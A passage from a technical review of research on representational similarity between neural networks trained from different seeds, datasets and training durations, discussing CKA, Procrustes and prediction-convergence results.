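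Averaging an image's share over all epochs gives a score for how early networks learn it. These scores correlated at 0.99 between two separate groups of 13 ResNet-50s. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another image network. It was still 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet, which misclassified 45% of images, compared with 24% for ResNet-50.

Networks no longer learned images in the same order when Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels of a small set of mammal photographs. For each image, they measured the share of networks that classified it correctly. They summarised these shares with an index that is 0 when each image is classified correctly by all the networks or by none, and about 2 when the shares follow a bell curve. The index never rose above 0.22 during training on the true labels. With shuffled labels, it stayed at 1.07 or higher on the training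 images, even though the networks eventually memorised all of them.

However, the shared order also disappeared on some artificial datasets with a learnable rule. On small striped patterns in 12 classes that differed in orientation and colour, 100 networks reached similar accuracy but learned the patterns in different orders. A shared order therefore needs more than a learnable rule. Hacohen and colleagues suggest that real datasets have a common structure that their artificial ones lack. The images alone don't determine the order, since AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in an order that correlated only 0.35 with the neural networks' order.

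### Keeping the labels fixed

Shuffling the labels removes the rule but also makes the training set harder to fit. According to the curves that Attri and Guth fitted to their results, a network needed about 12 passes through the 50,000 training images to reach 95% training accuracy with true labels, and about 36 with random ones. Random labels also required wider networks as the training set grew. The memorising networks of Morcos and colleagues may have ended up less alike because they had no rule to learn, or because fitting the labels took more training and more of their capacity. A better test would keep the labels the same and vary whether the networks generalise.

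Grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later generalises, offers a way to test this. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. Every transformer fitted its training sums within 250 steps, but those that learned the rule took 6,500 to 21,000 steps to reach 95% accuracy on new sums. Seven others memorised the same kind of sums, also with correct answers, but never generalised.

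The networks that generalised had simpler weights. The effective rank of one weight matrix, which measures how many directions it substantially uses, fell by about 60% in these networks and by only 15–23% in those that just memorised. Before the networks generalised, Mehendale and Chopra had to keep at least 27 to 53 directions in each weight matrix to preserve the outputs to within 10%. Afterwards, 8 to 13 were enough. The constraint account depends on this kind of simplicity, but two networks could both become simple and still rely on different directions.

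Mehendale and Chopra did compare seeds in a simpler network with one hidden layer. The hidden layers matched after a rotation, although networks with different seeds used different Fourier coordinates, meaning they built their answers from different periodic functions of the inputs. The hidden layers didn't match those of networks trained on another task or on random labels, but this comparison again changes the labels. Networks that master modular addition don't always use the same method. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) cites an earlier finding that trained networks split between a "clock" algorithm, which represents numbers as positions on a circle, and a qualitatively different "pizza" algorithm.

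Other researchers have changed the amount of training data instead. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) compares diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step and need no labels. Pairs of networks learned from non-overlapping sets of up to 100,000 celebrity photographs. Each network memorised its photographs when the sets were small, but when they were large, the two networks generated nearly identical images from the same noise. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) reports the same change in another type of diffusion model. The outputs of separately trained networks differed with 1 or 10 training images and had converged by 10,000 to 100,000.

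Two networks can become less alike during training even when the size of the dataset stays the same. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), two diffusion models trained on separate sets of 2,048 photographs at first generated nearly identical images, then increasingly different ones as they began to memorise. The networks, data and task stayed the same throughout, and the models agreed less as they generalised less.

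These are strong results about outputs, but the two networks in each pair had different photographs to memorise, which alone would make their outputs differ. If both had memorised the same photographs, they might have generated the same images. Memorising constrains a classifier's outputs less, because its training labels don't determine what it should predict for other images. None of the three experiments shows whether hidden layers became more alike.

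Generalising alone needn't make them so, since low error on new data doesn't fix the hidden layer of a two-layer linear network, as Braun and colleagues proved. Among networks that fit their training data, those with the lowest possible error on a further dataset satisfy

$$W_2W_1=\Sigma_{yx}\Sigma_{xx}^{+}+\tilde Z P_u .$$

The first term on the right is the simplest fit to the training data, with $\Sigma_{xx}^{+}$ a generalised inverse of $\Sigma_{xx}$. $P_u$ selects the input directions that never occurred in training, and $\tilde Z$ is the correction needed in those directions to fit the further data. The equation restricts only the product $W_2W_1$, so low test error alone cannot explain any similarity between the hidden layers of generalising networks.

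### More complex tasks

The constraint account also predicts that networks will become more alike as their task gets harder. Random labels are hard to fit and don't make networks more alike, but that isn't the kind of difficulty Cao and Yamins mean. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction on 3,400 recurrent networks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and feeds its hidden activations back into itself, so it can remember earlier inputs.

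Huang and colleagues trained networks on four tasks, with 50 seeds for each setting. The networks had to remember the latest signal on several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, generate sine waves, or keep track of a moving position. They made the tasks more complex by adding channels or, for position tracking, a third dimension. They stopped training shortly after a network reached a fixed loss for its task, so differences in training performance can't explain the results.

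They compared the networks in three ways. For the dynamics, they fitted a matrix $A$ to each network that predicts its next state from recent ones. They then measured how far apart two such matrices remained after the best rotation or reflection $C$. For the weights, they compared the recurrent weight matrices $W$ after the best reordering $P$ of the units:

$$d_{\text{dyn}}=\min_{C}\|A_X-CA_YC^{-1}\|_F,\qquad d_{\text{weights}}=\min_P\|W_X-P^\top W_YP\|_F .$$

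For behaviour, they measured how much the loss varied across seeds on sequences longer than those in training.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for high-rank or dense weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

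The differences in dynamics between networks were too large to be explained by sampling variation. Huang and colleagues found that the distance between two samples of activity from the same network was, on average, about a tenth of the distance between networks. Requiring a longer memory or an additional output in the pulse task had the same effects as adding channels.

Networks trained on more complex tasks computed in more similar ways but had less similar weights. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the difference in weights to feature learning. A network can solve a simple task largely with the random features it starts with, but a complex task forces its weights to change more. The weights of separate networks then move further from their different starting points and end up further apart. To test this, the researchers varied the strength of feature learning while keeping the task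 the same. Stronger feature learning again made the dynamics more alike and the weights less alike.

This experiment also bears on generalisation, because the task stayed fixed while performance on new inputs changed. In three of the four tasks, networks with stronger feature learning, which had more similar dynamics, did worse on longer sequences, and their losses varied more. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that better generalisation makes networks alike, although longer sequences are a demanding test and these networks hadn't memorised arbitrary answers.

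The two penalties in the last row of the table also left the task unchanged. One favoured low-rank weight matrices and the other favoured matrices with many zeros. Both made networks more alike on all three measures. This fits the view that a preference for simple weights is what makes networks more alike, whether or not they also generalise better.

Huang and colleagues compared networks of different widths using the maximal update parameterisation, which keeps feature learning about equally strong at all widths. Under the usual scaling, they note, wider recurrent networks can drift towards the lazy regime, which can make their dynamics less alike. They found that larger networks had more similar weights, but this may be partly an effect of normalisation. They divided the distance between weights by the number of weights, and that quantity also falls with width for two unrelated random matrices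 at the scale used for the initial weights. The result for dynamics doesn't have this problem.

Huang and colleagues also compared hidden activations with SVCCA, which ignores how one state leads to the next. By this measure, none of the four changes had a consistent effect. The team argues that a static comparison misses what matters, because a recurrent network computes through the sequence of its states. That is reasonable, but their results then support the contravariance principle only for dynamics, not for the subspace-level similarity that researchers usually measure in image classifiers.

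In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), static similarity between seeds, measured by CKA, increased with the number of tasks that a network learned together. Networks trained on the same combination of tasks scored at least 0.89. However, the paper used only three seeds, and CKA can change without any change in what a network can do. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that moving a layer's representations of one class far enough from those of another can sharply lower the CKA between the original layer and the altered copy, even though the same linear classifier still separates the two classes by the same margin. Networks trained on a single task might therefore score lower partly because they place the same groups of inputs at different distances from each other.

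## How much of the similarity comes from shared training data?

In most cross-seed experiments, the networks train on the same examples, which might be why they are similar. From most to least sharing, two networks can train on the same examples in the same order, on the same examples in different orders, on different samples from one source (such as two halves of a photo collection), or on data from different sources (such as texts in two languages).

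Networks trained from different seeds usually see the same examples in a different order, because the seed normally controls the order as well as the initial weights. The ImageNet networks of Kapoor and colleagues differed in both. Large general-purpose models are harder to classify. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) calls models "independently trained" when their designs, objectives and data selection differ, even if their data overlap, because it regards fully independent data as unattainable at that scale. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can link these models further.

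### Identical data in an identical order

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten convolutional networks on the same CIFAR-10 images in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. For each layer, they measured the distances between a network's responses to every pair of 1,000 test images. They scored the similarity of two networks as the squared correlation between their sets of distances. A score of 100% means that both networks separate the images in the same way.

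The score fell with depth, reaching 44% in the last layer (a correlation of 0.66), yet the networks were almost equally accurate, at 84.4% to 85.9%. The lowest score was 71% in a second design and 62% in AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

Part of the drop to 44% comes from the choice of distance measure. Mehrer and colleagues used one minus the correlation between two responses, which can change when a layer's activations are rotated. Rotation doesn't change Euclidean distance, and with that measure the last-layer score was 74%. But Euclidean distance also reflects how strongly a network responds overall, which can hide finer differences between networks.

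The networks represented categories much more similarly than individual images. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses within each category and compared the distances between the ten averages, the last-layer score rose from 44% to 88%. The networks differed mostly in how they arranged images within a category, which the classification task hardly constrains. The training method also affects similarity. With the same data, dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, raised the score for individual images to 65% at the best setting.

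None of these experiments changed the order of the examples while keeping the initial weights fixed, so the effect of order alone remains unknown. Changing only the initial weights is enough to produce large differences between networks.

### Different samples from one source

Mehrer and colleagues also trained networks on separate sets of images from the same categories. Similarity between these networks fell with depth about as much as it did between networks trained on the same images. If shared images were the main reason for similarity, using separate images should have caused a much larger drop.

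Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied the overlap between two networks' training sets in steps. In each pair of sets, a share $\alpha$ of the examples in every class appeared in both sets, and the rest appeared in only one. At $\alpha=0$ the two networks learned from different samples of the same source, and at $\alpha=1$ they learned from the same examples. Both networks in a pair had the same architecture. They trained ten pairs for each image setting and six for each text setting, and compared the networks within each pair mainly by CKA.

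ResNet-18 networks trained on separate images from CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, two datasets of small photographs, had a CKA similarity of about 0.45 to 0.49. Training on identical images raised it by about 0.12, so networks with no images in common reached roughly four-fifths of the score of networks with identical training sets. Even with identical sets, CKA was about 0.4 below 1, the score for a perfect match.

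These proportions are only a rough guide, because CKA responds strongly to classes and both networks in a pair always learned the same ones. The score at zero overlap may mostly reflect those shared classes. The finding that similarity rises with overlap is more secure, since it also held in nearly all the other settings, including image-generating networks and small language models.

Li, Vu and colleagues tested the effect of the task separately from the effect of the data. In one set of experiments, they varied how many classes two networks had in common, but networks with more classes in common also shared more images. To keep the images constant, they made 800,000 images that each contained a digit and a coloured shape, gave every network the same images, and varied the labels. At the lowest task overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At intermediate levels,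 each network learned two attributes, one of which its partner also learned. At the highest level, both learned the shape, digit and colour.

Similarity rose with task overlap, so identical images alone don't produce the greatest similarity. But the number of classes also rose, from 8 or 10 at the lowest level of overlap to 800 at the highest. The tasks became more complex as well as more alike, and according to the contravariance principle, greater complexity alone should increase similarity. Li, Vu and colleagues also found that overlap in data and task together was more informative about similarity than either alone.

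### Why separate samples can lead to the same result

A large sample reveals the statistics of its source, and another large sample reveals nearly the same statistics. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise, show what this means for a trained network. If $x$ is a clean image and $y$ the same image with noise added, the denoiser with the smallest average squared error is

$$f^*(y)=\mathbb E[x\mid y],$$

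the average of all clean images that could have produced $y$, weighted by their probability. This function depends on the source of the images but not on the particular sample. Two networks that both come close to it must give similar outputs, even if they have no training image in common.

This explains the earlier result that two denoisers trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces generate nearly identical images. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* describes the change as a fall in model variance, the part of a network's error that depends on which sample it was trained on. Duplicates were first removed from the face dataset, so repeated photographs can't explain the agreement.

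Some of the agreement requires no deep network at all. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two neural architectures and a linear denoiser, each trained on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. All of them generated visibly similar images from the same starting noise, although the linear denoiser's were worse, especially around edges. The best linear denoiser is

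$$f(y)=\mu+\Sigma(\Sigma+\sigma^2I)^{-1}(y-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training images, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $I$ is the identity matrix. It uses nothing else from the data. Two large samples have similar means and covariances, so they lead to similar denoisers. This supports the part of the early-shaping account that credits shared input statistics.

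Using the same noise to generate images from two models can also make the images more alike. Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, and *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) reports that two models trained on only 500 images each can generate similar pictures if both receive the same sequence of added noise. Similar pictures therefore don't prove that two models have learned the same function. Comparing the models' outputs on the same noisy image, one step at a time, is a more direct test.

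### A theorem about weights

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem about two networks with the same architecture, each trained on its own sample of $N$ examples from a common source. The theorem gives conditions under which the main directions in their weights agree as $N$ grows.

Let $\widehat\Sigma_A^{(\ell)}$ be the covariance of the inputs to layer $\ell$, measured on A's sample, and let $\Sigma_A^{(\ell)}$ be the covariance that unlimited data would give. Let $\mathcal U_A^{(\ell)}$ be the subspace spanned by the $k$ dominant directions of the layer's weights, and define the same quantities for B. The distance $d$ between two such subspaces ranges from 0 to 1. The theorem makes four assumptions.

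- Spectral selection: training makes $\mathcal U_A^{(\ell)}$ equal to the $k$ directions in which the layer's inputs vary most, that is, the top $k$ eigenvectors of $\widehat\Sigma_A^{(\ell)}$. The same holds for B.
- Concentration: with high probability, each measured covariance is within $\varepsilon_\ell$ of its unlimited-data value.
- Eigengap: the $k$-th largest variance exceeds the next one by at least $\delta_\ell>0$, so that the top $k$ directions are well defined.
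- Stability: if the two networks' subspaces are close in one layer, the input covariances of the next layer are close too. The gap between the covariances at layer $\ell$ is at most a constant, $L_\ell$, times the distance between the subspaces one layer earlier.

The proof rests on the Davis–Kahan theorem, which implies that changing a covariance matrix by $\varepsilon$ moves its top $k$ directions by at most $2\varepsilon/\delta$. In the first layer, both networks receive inputs with the same true covariance. Each network's subspace is within $2\varepsilon_1/\delta_1$ of the true one, so the two subspaces are within $4\varepsilon_1/\delta_1$ of each other. In later layers, any difference inherited from the layer before adds to the sampling error:

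$$d\big(\mathcal U_A^{(\ell)},\mathcal U_B^{(\ell)}\big)\le\frac{2}{\delta_\ell}\Big(2\varepsilon_\ell+L_\ell\,d\big(\mathcal U_A^{(\ell-1)},\mathcal U_B^{(\ell-1)}\big)\Big).$$

If every $\varepsilon_\ell$ shrinks to zero as the samples grow, so does the distance at every layer of a network with fixed depth.

For a finite sample, the bound can weaken quickly with depth. If $\varepsilon_\ell=0.01$ and $\delta_\ell=L_\ell=1$ in every layer, the bound is 0.04 in the first layer, 0.12 in the second, 0.28 in the third and 0.60 in the fourth. In the fifth it exceeds 1, so it no longer excludes anything.

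Kaushik and colleagues say that spectral selection remains an open problem for broad classes of nonlinear networks. There is reason to doubt that the assumption holds in general, because it involves only a layer's inputs. Even in a two-layer linear network, the targets also affect the weights, which can come to favour a low-variance direction if it predicts the targets.

The other assumptions aren't guaranteed either. Standard results prove concentration for fixed features, but Kaushik and colleagues have to assume it for learned ones. Stability fails, for example, when B is a copy of A with the units of its first hidden layer in a different order. The first-layer subspaces are identical, so stability requires the covariances in the next layer to be equal. But reordering the units also reorders the entries of the covariance matrix. The theorem can therefore apply to separately initialised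 networks only after their hidden units have been matched.

The theorem is best read as a precise account of how shared statistics could replace shared examples, not as evidence that they do so in practice. Agreement between weight subspaces also isn't the same as similarity between hidden activations.

### Data from different sources

Kaushik and colleagues also tested nine ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch on largely separate datasets, such as everyday photographs, medical scans and house numbers. They rebuilt the convolutional filters of five of these networks, one at a time, using patterns found in the other eight. With patterns that covered 80% of the variance, average accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 77.9%.

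This is weaker evidence of shared features than it may seem, because the method treats each small spatial filter as a separate item, and a three-by-three filter has only nine numbers. The result shows that filters have similar shapes across datasets, but not that the networks combine them into similar detectors.

Comparisons of activations suggest that training on data from different sources reduces similarity more in late layers. *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data* (2023) compares detectors trained on real images with detectors trained on computer-generated images. Mean CKA was about 0.70 in the layers that extract features but only about 0.32 in the layers that turn them into detections. The two detectors in each comparison started from the same seed, so different initial weights don't explain the lower figure.

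*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared models from the Goldfish family, small transformers each trained on text in a single, different language and with its own vocabulary. The main experiment covered nine languages, with 125 million parameters and about 1,000 megabytes of text per model. Zhou and colleagues gave two models translations of the same sentences and computed CKA between their responses. As a control, they repeated the comparison with one model's sentences shuffled.

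On one standard set of translations, last-layer CKA averaged 0.78 for correctly paired sentences and 0.17 for shuffled ones. The correct pairings scored higher at every layer and for all 36 language pairs. The scores fell to 0.38 and 0.03 when the comparison used individual words instead of whole sentences, so much of the agreement reflects the meaning of whole sentences.

Models trained on related languages were more similar. CKA was 0.82 between the English and German models but 0.64 between the Chinese and Arabic models. Across the 36 pairs, CKA correlated more strongly with the difference in grammar (−0.64) than with the models' average prediction error (−0.43). Models trained on different amounts of text in the same language were more alike than models of different languages.

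CKA also rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Between 10 and 100 megabytes, the model grew from 39 million to 125 million parameters, which may explain part of that increase. CKA also rose from 5 to 10 and from 100 to 1,000 megabytes, where model size stayed the same.

Zhou and colleagues then fitted a rotation from one model's activations to another's on about 4,000 translated sentence pairs and tested it on about 1,000 others. After the rotation, the nearest sentence in the other model was the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% before. More flexible maps came closer to the target activations on average but found the correct translation only 81% of the time.

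The German model could also use information from the rotated English activations. Zhou and colleagues ran the English model on a sentence about one country's capital, rotated its activations for the country's name, and inserted them into the German model as it processed a sentence about another country. This made the first country's capital a more likely answer in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for activations from the German model itself and about half for random ones. The paper describes this as flipping the prediction, but it counted any increase in the answer's probability. The team also chose the layer where the replacement began based on the results, so the rates may be somewhat optimistic.

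Hidden English text is unlikely to explain the similarity, since an audit found at most 0.1% English in the other languages' training data. The similarity is also not limited to one family of models. Five larger models from different research groups, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained on a different language, had an average CKA of 0.71, compared with 0.18 after shuffling. The experiment removes shared examples and vocabulary, but the texts still describe the same world, and all human languages have some structure in common.

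### The same networks on other test images

A similarity score also depends on the test inputs, so networks that match on familiar data may differ on other data. Kapoor and colleagues compared pairs of ImageNet networks, differing only in random seed, on 17 sets of altered images. Some sets contained sketches, silhouettes or outlines, and others had inverted colours, added noise, or the texture of one object on the shape of another. The networks stayed the same between tests, so any change in the Procrustes score came from the images.

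Early layers stayed about as similar on the altered images as on ordinary ones, while deep layers became less alike. Similarity fell more on image sets where accuracy was lower. This link was minimal in the first layers and grew stronger with depth in every architecture. Networks trained without labels also stayed similar in their early layers and diverged in their deeper ones.

Kapoor and colleagues suggest that early layers detect edges and textures, which survive most of these changes, while deeper layers depend on features specific to the task. The findings of Mehrer and colleagues raise the more specific possibility that deep layers are similar mainly in how they represent categories. If so, they should become much less similar on images that the networks can no longer classify. The correlation with accuracy fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because badly distorting an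 image may reduce both accuracy and similarity without one causing the other.

Familiar inputs can also expose differences. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* reports that the two face models trained on separate sets of 100,000 photographs agreed when they started from heavy noise but diverged when the noise was slight. With heavy noise, a model can recover only the broad structure of a face, which both training sets reveal equally well, while with slight noise it has to recover the fine detail. A single score on a single test set can miss disagreement on unfamiliar inputs or at low noise.

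### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Networks can be substantially similar without sharing training examples. Networks trained on separate photographs kept most of the CKA similarity seen between networks with identical training sets, and language models with no language in common still matched well after a rotation. But sharing data doesn't guarantee a close match, since networks that saw the same images in the same order still differed greatly in their deeper layers.

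Training on the same examples makes networks more similar, but the gain was modest in the one study that varied the overlap directly. Using data with similar statistics, categories and subject matter seems to matter more, though no experiment here removed all three similarities at once. The experiments with separate data compared outputs, weights or whole layers, so they don't show whether sharing examples matters more for matching individual units.

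## Does longer training bring networks closer together?

Kapoor and colleagues found that image networks gain most of their similarity in the first epoch. They trained pairs of convolutional networks on ImageNet for 80 epochs and computed the Procrustes score within each pair before training and after each of the first ten epochs. The earliest layers hardly changed in similarity, and some became slightly less alike. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern, as did a vision transformer tracked for 25 epochs.

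Kapoor and colleagues also compared networks from each early epoch with a fully trained one, to test whether networks are alike after one epoch only because they pass through the same intermediate stage. Similarity to the fully trained network also rose sharply in the first epoch and then levelled off, so networks already resembled it after one epoch.

Mehrer and colleagues trained their ten CIFAR-10 networks for 350 epochs and found that the networks became less similar. In the last layer, similarity was highest right after the first epoch and fell until about epoch 50. After that, each network resembled its own later states more than it resembled the other networks. Similarity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.91 across epochs, and Mehrer and colleagues conclude from this that training on the task increases individual differences. However, both quantities changed steadily with time,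 so they would probably have correlated strongly whatever the cause.

These two results conflict less than they seem to. Mehrer and colleagues began comparing networks after the first epoch, so their curve leaves out the initial rise in similarity. Kapoor and colleagues saw a plateau after that rise, with a slight decline in some of the CIFAR-100 networks. The steeper fall that Mehrer and colleagues found may be partly due to their use of correlation distance, which is affected by differences that don't change a Procrustes score. Further training did not bring the networks much closer in either experiment.

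### Predictions converge, diverge and converge again

The similarity of language models' predictions changes less regularly during training. Fehlauer and colleagues studied this in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds per size. They define convergence as the negative KL divergence between two seeds' next-token probabilities, averaged over pairs of seeds and over preceding texts. Its maximum is 0, reached when both models always give the same probabilities. They used 4,662 held-out tokens from the Pile, the collection of English documents on which the models trained.

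Earlier researchers had measured similarity by correlating the probabilities that two models gave to the correct tokens. Fehlauer and colleagues object that correlation can mislead. Untrained models give nearly the same probability to every token, so two of them make almost identical predictions. Their correlation is still near zero, because the small variations in each model's probabilities are random.

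Convergence went through four phases. Each training step processes about two million tokens.

| Phase | Training steps | Similarity of predictions | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to about 16 | Almost constant | Nearly equal probability for every token |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises steeply | Each token's overall frequency, whatever the context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls steeply | Tokens that depend on the context, in ways that differ between seeds |
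| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 to the end | Rises slowly, mainly in larger models | Tokens that depend increasingly on earlier parts of the text |

The last phase begins at about the time induction heads form. These are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

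The models' average error fell throughout, even while their predictions became less similar. This can happen when models learn the same things in a different order. Suppose there are two contexts, each with two possible next words, and the right word has a probability of 0.9 in each. Two untrained models give each word a probability of 0.5, so their average loss is 0.69 and the divergence between them is 0. Then one model learns the first context and the other learns the second. Each model's loss falls to 0.51, but the divergence rises to 0.44. Once both models have learned both contexts, the loss is 0.33 and the divergence is 0 again.

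Predictions must converge eventually if the loss gets close enough to its minimum. Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which each model's loss exceeds the lowest possible value, measured with natural logarithms. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about probability distributions, limits the average distance between either model's predictions and the true probabilities to $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. This distance, called total variation, is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of tokens. The average distance between the two models is then at most

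$$\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}+\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}=\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

If two models each have an excess loss of 0.02, their predictions can differ by at most 0.2 in total variation on average. At an excess loss of 0.5 or more, the bound allows any difference, because total variation never exceeds 1. A model too small to get near the minimum loss may therefore never agree with its counterparts.

The effect of size fits this reasoning. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest stayed about as far apart as the third phase had left them and ended with roughly the same convergence score as before training. The result for the largest size may be an underestimate, because one of the five runs that Fehlauer and colleagues used, seed 3, was unusual. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which released most of these training runs, reports that seed 3 was one of two runs,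 out of ten with 410 million parameters, that had sudden spikes in loss and unusual accuracy.

Similarity also varied widely between words. Models' predictions of frequent tokens stayed fairly similar during the third phase, but those of rare tokens diverged sharply and ended less alike than before training. Predictions of function words, such as determiners and pronouns, ended more alike than those of nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words are also more frequent, but a regression that included these properties together supported the main results. Models also agreed strongly on tokens that they could predict with near certainty by the end of training.

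The pattern in Pythia's next-token probabilities broadly held when the models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. The MultiBERT models, which fill in missing words, also diverged and then slowly reconverged, but they have no public checkpoints between the start and step 20,000 that could show the earlier phases. Those phases fall in a period when the learning rate was still rising, so its schedule may have influenced their timing.

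### Agreement on answers

When van der Wal and colleagues compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions, they too found an early peak. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{a-a_0}{1-a_0},$$

where $a$ is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer and $a_0$ the share expected by chance. Agreement between seeds peaked at about $\kappa=0.7$ near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end, at step 143,000. With four equally popular options, these values would mean the same answer on about 78% and 63% of questions.

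When agreement peaked, the models had only just begun to answer better than chance. They agreed because they made the same kinds of guesses, perhaps based on common words, not because they had found the right answers. As their accuracy improved, they agreed less.

Van der Wal and colleagues also compared each model's answers during training with its final answers. Agreement stayed at about 0.5 between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then rose. Over the rest of training, each model settled on its own final answers without agreeing more with models trained from other seeds. Mehrer and colleagues had found much the same pattern in the hidden layers of their CIFAR-10 networks.

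Kappa shows no clear sign of the slow reconvergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found. The two measures can disagree because a multiple-choice answer depends only on which option the model rates highest. Two models' probabilities can move closer together without changing either model's answer, and a small difference in probabilities can change the answer when two options are rated nearly equally.

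### Hidden layers on a different schedule

Kapoor and colleagues compared the hidden layers of Pythia models with 160 million parameters, a size that both studies of predictions also included. At 154 points in training, they gave models with different seeds the same sentences and computed Procrustes scores at the beginning, middle and end of the network. Similarity peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly, even though the models' predictions kept improving up to 300 billion tokens.

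The hidden layers were most alike at about step 4,000 to 5,000, roughly 3% of the way through training. The models' predictions had already diverged sharply by then, so neither kind of similarity can be used as a proxy for the other.

The mismatch has at least two possible explanations. A Procrustes score depends most on the directions in which a layer's activations vary most across the test sentences, whereas a prediction can depend on a small difference in a direction with little variation. The tests also used different texts, with Kapoor and colleagues taking theirs from a benchmark of sentence pairs and Fehlauer and colleagues using text similar to the training data.

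The hidden layers of models trained from different seeds seem to acquire similar information at similar times. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict linguistic properties such as parts of speech from the activations. The probes became much more accurate between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then stayed about level for most properties, except in the smallest models. The timing was nearly the same across seeds. This fits the early peak in Procrustes similarity, but two models can contain the same information but arrange it differently.

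The experiments also differ in how often they repeated the training data. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens from a collection of roughly that size, so most of the text late in training was new. The image networks trained on the same photographs dozens or hundreds of times. Repeated passes over the same data give a network more chances to fit accidental details. This might explain why Mehrer and colleagues found a clear decline in similarity while similarity in the language models' hidden layers mostly levelled off, though no experiment here compares fresh and repeated data directly.

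### Some directions settle, others keep changing

*SVCCA* (2017), which introduced the CCA variant of that name, compared each layer with itself at different times in training and found that layers settle in order, starting with those nearest the input. The paper proposes saving computation by freezing the lower layers one after another while the rest continue to train. However, an average score for a layer can hide changes in parts of it.

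Morcos and colleagues found a similar difference between directions within one layer. They compared a layer at various times during training with its state at the end. Many of the canonical correlations were still changing well after the network had reached its final performance.

To see which directions were responsible, Morcos and colleagues compared the layer early in training with the same layer at the halfway point. They then tracked the 100 directions that had changed least and the 100 that had changed most. The first group remained stable for the rest of training, while the second quickly stopped resembling its earlier state. The same happened in two recurrent networks trained on text. They concluded that the stable directions probably carry the information needed for the task and the changing ones mostly noise, which is why PWCCA gives more weight to directions that account for more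 of the layer.

*SVCCA* provides some support for this interpretation, since trained networks performed just as well when restricted to a small, carefully chosen set of directions. But Morcos and colleagues compared each network only with itself at different points in training. This stability doesn't imply similarity across seeds, because two networks could each settle early on a different set of directions.

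The distinction matters for deciding whether the plateau that Kapoor and colleagues found is real. Imagine two layers with 100 matched directions each. Ten of these carry 90% of the variance in equal shares and correlate perfectly between the networks by the end of the first epoch. The other 90 share the remaining 10% of the variance and start out uncorrelated, but by the end of training their correlation has risen to 0.5. With $\lambda_i$ the variance along direction $i$ and $\rho_i$ its correlation between the networks, the scores are

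$$s_{\text{Proc}}=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i},\qquad \text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2\rho_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \bar\rho_{\text{CCA}}=\frac1{100}\sum_i\rho_i .$$

| Measure | After the first epoch | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes score | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Linear CKA | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Mean CCA correlation | 0.10 | 0.55 |

This would look like early convergence followed by a near-plateau on a Procrustes curve, even though nine-tenths of the directions had become much more alike. Kapoor and colleagues say their measures may not detect this kind of slow change. A Procrustes plateau could also hide minor directions that are drifting apart.

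Longer training made slightly more individual neurons match across models in one study, but the gain had almost stopped by the halfway point. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, each with somewhat over 100 million parameters. They counted a neuron as universal if its best correlation with a neuron in another model was at least 0.5 higher than its best correlation after that other model's neurons were randomly mixed. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through training to 5.6% at the halfway point and 5.7% at three-quarters. Stricter and looser thresholds gave the same trend.

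### Why early differences last

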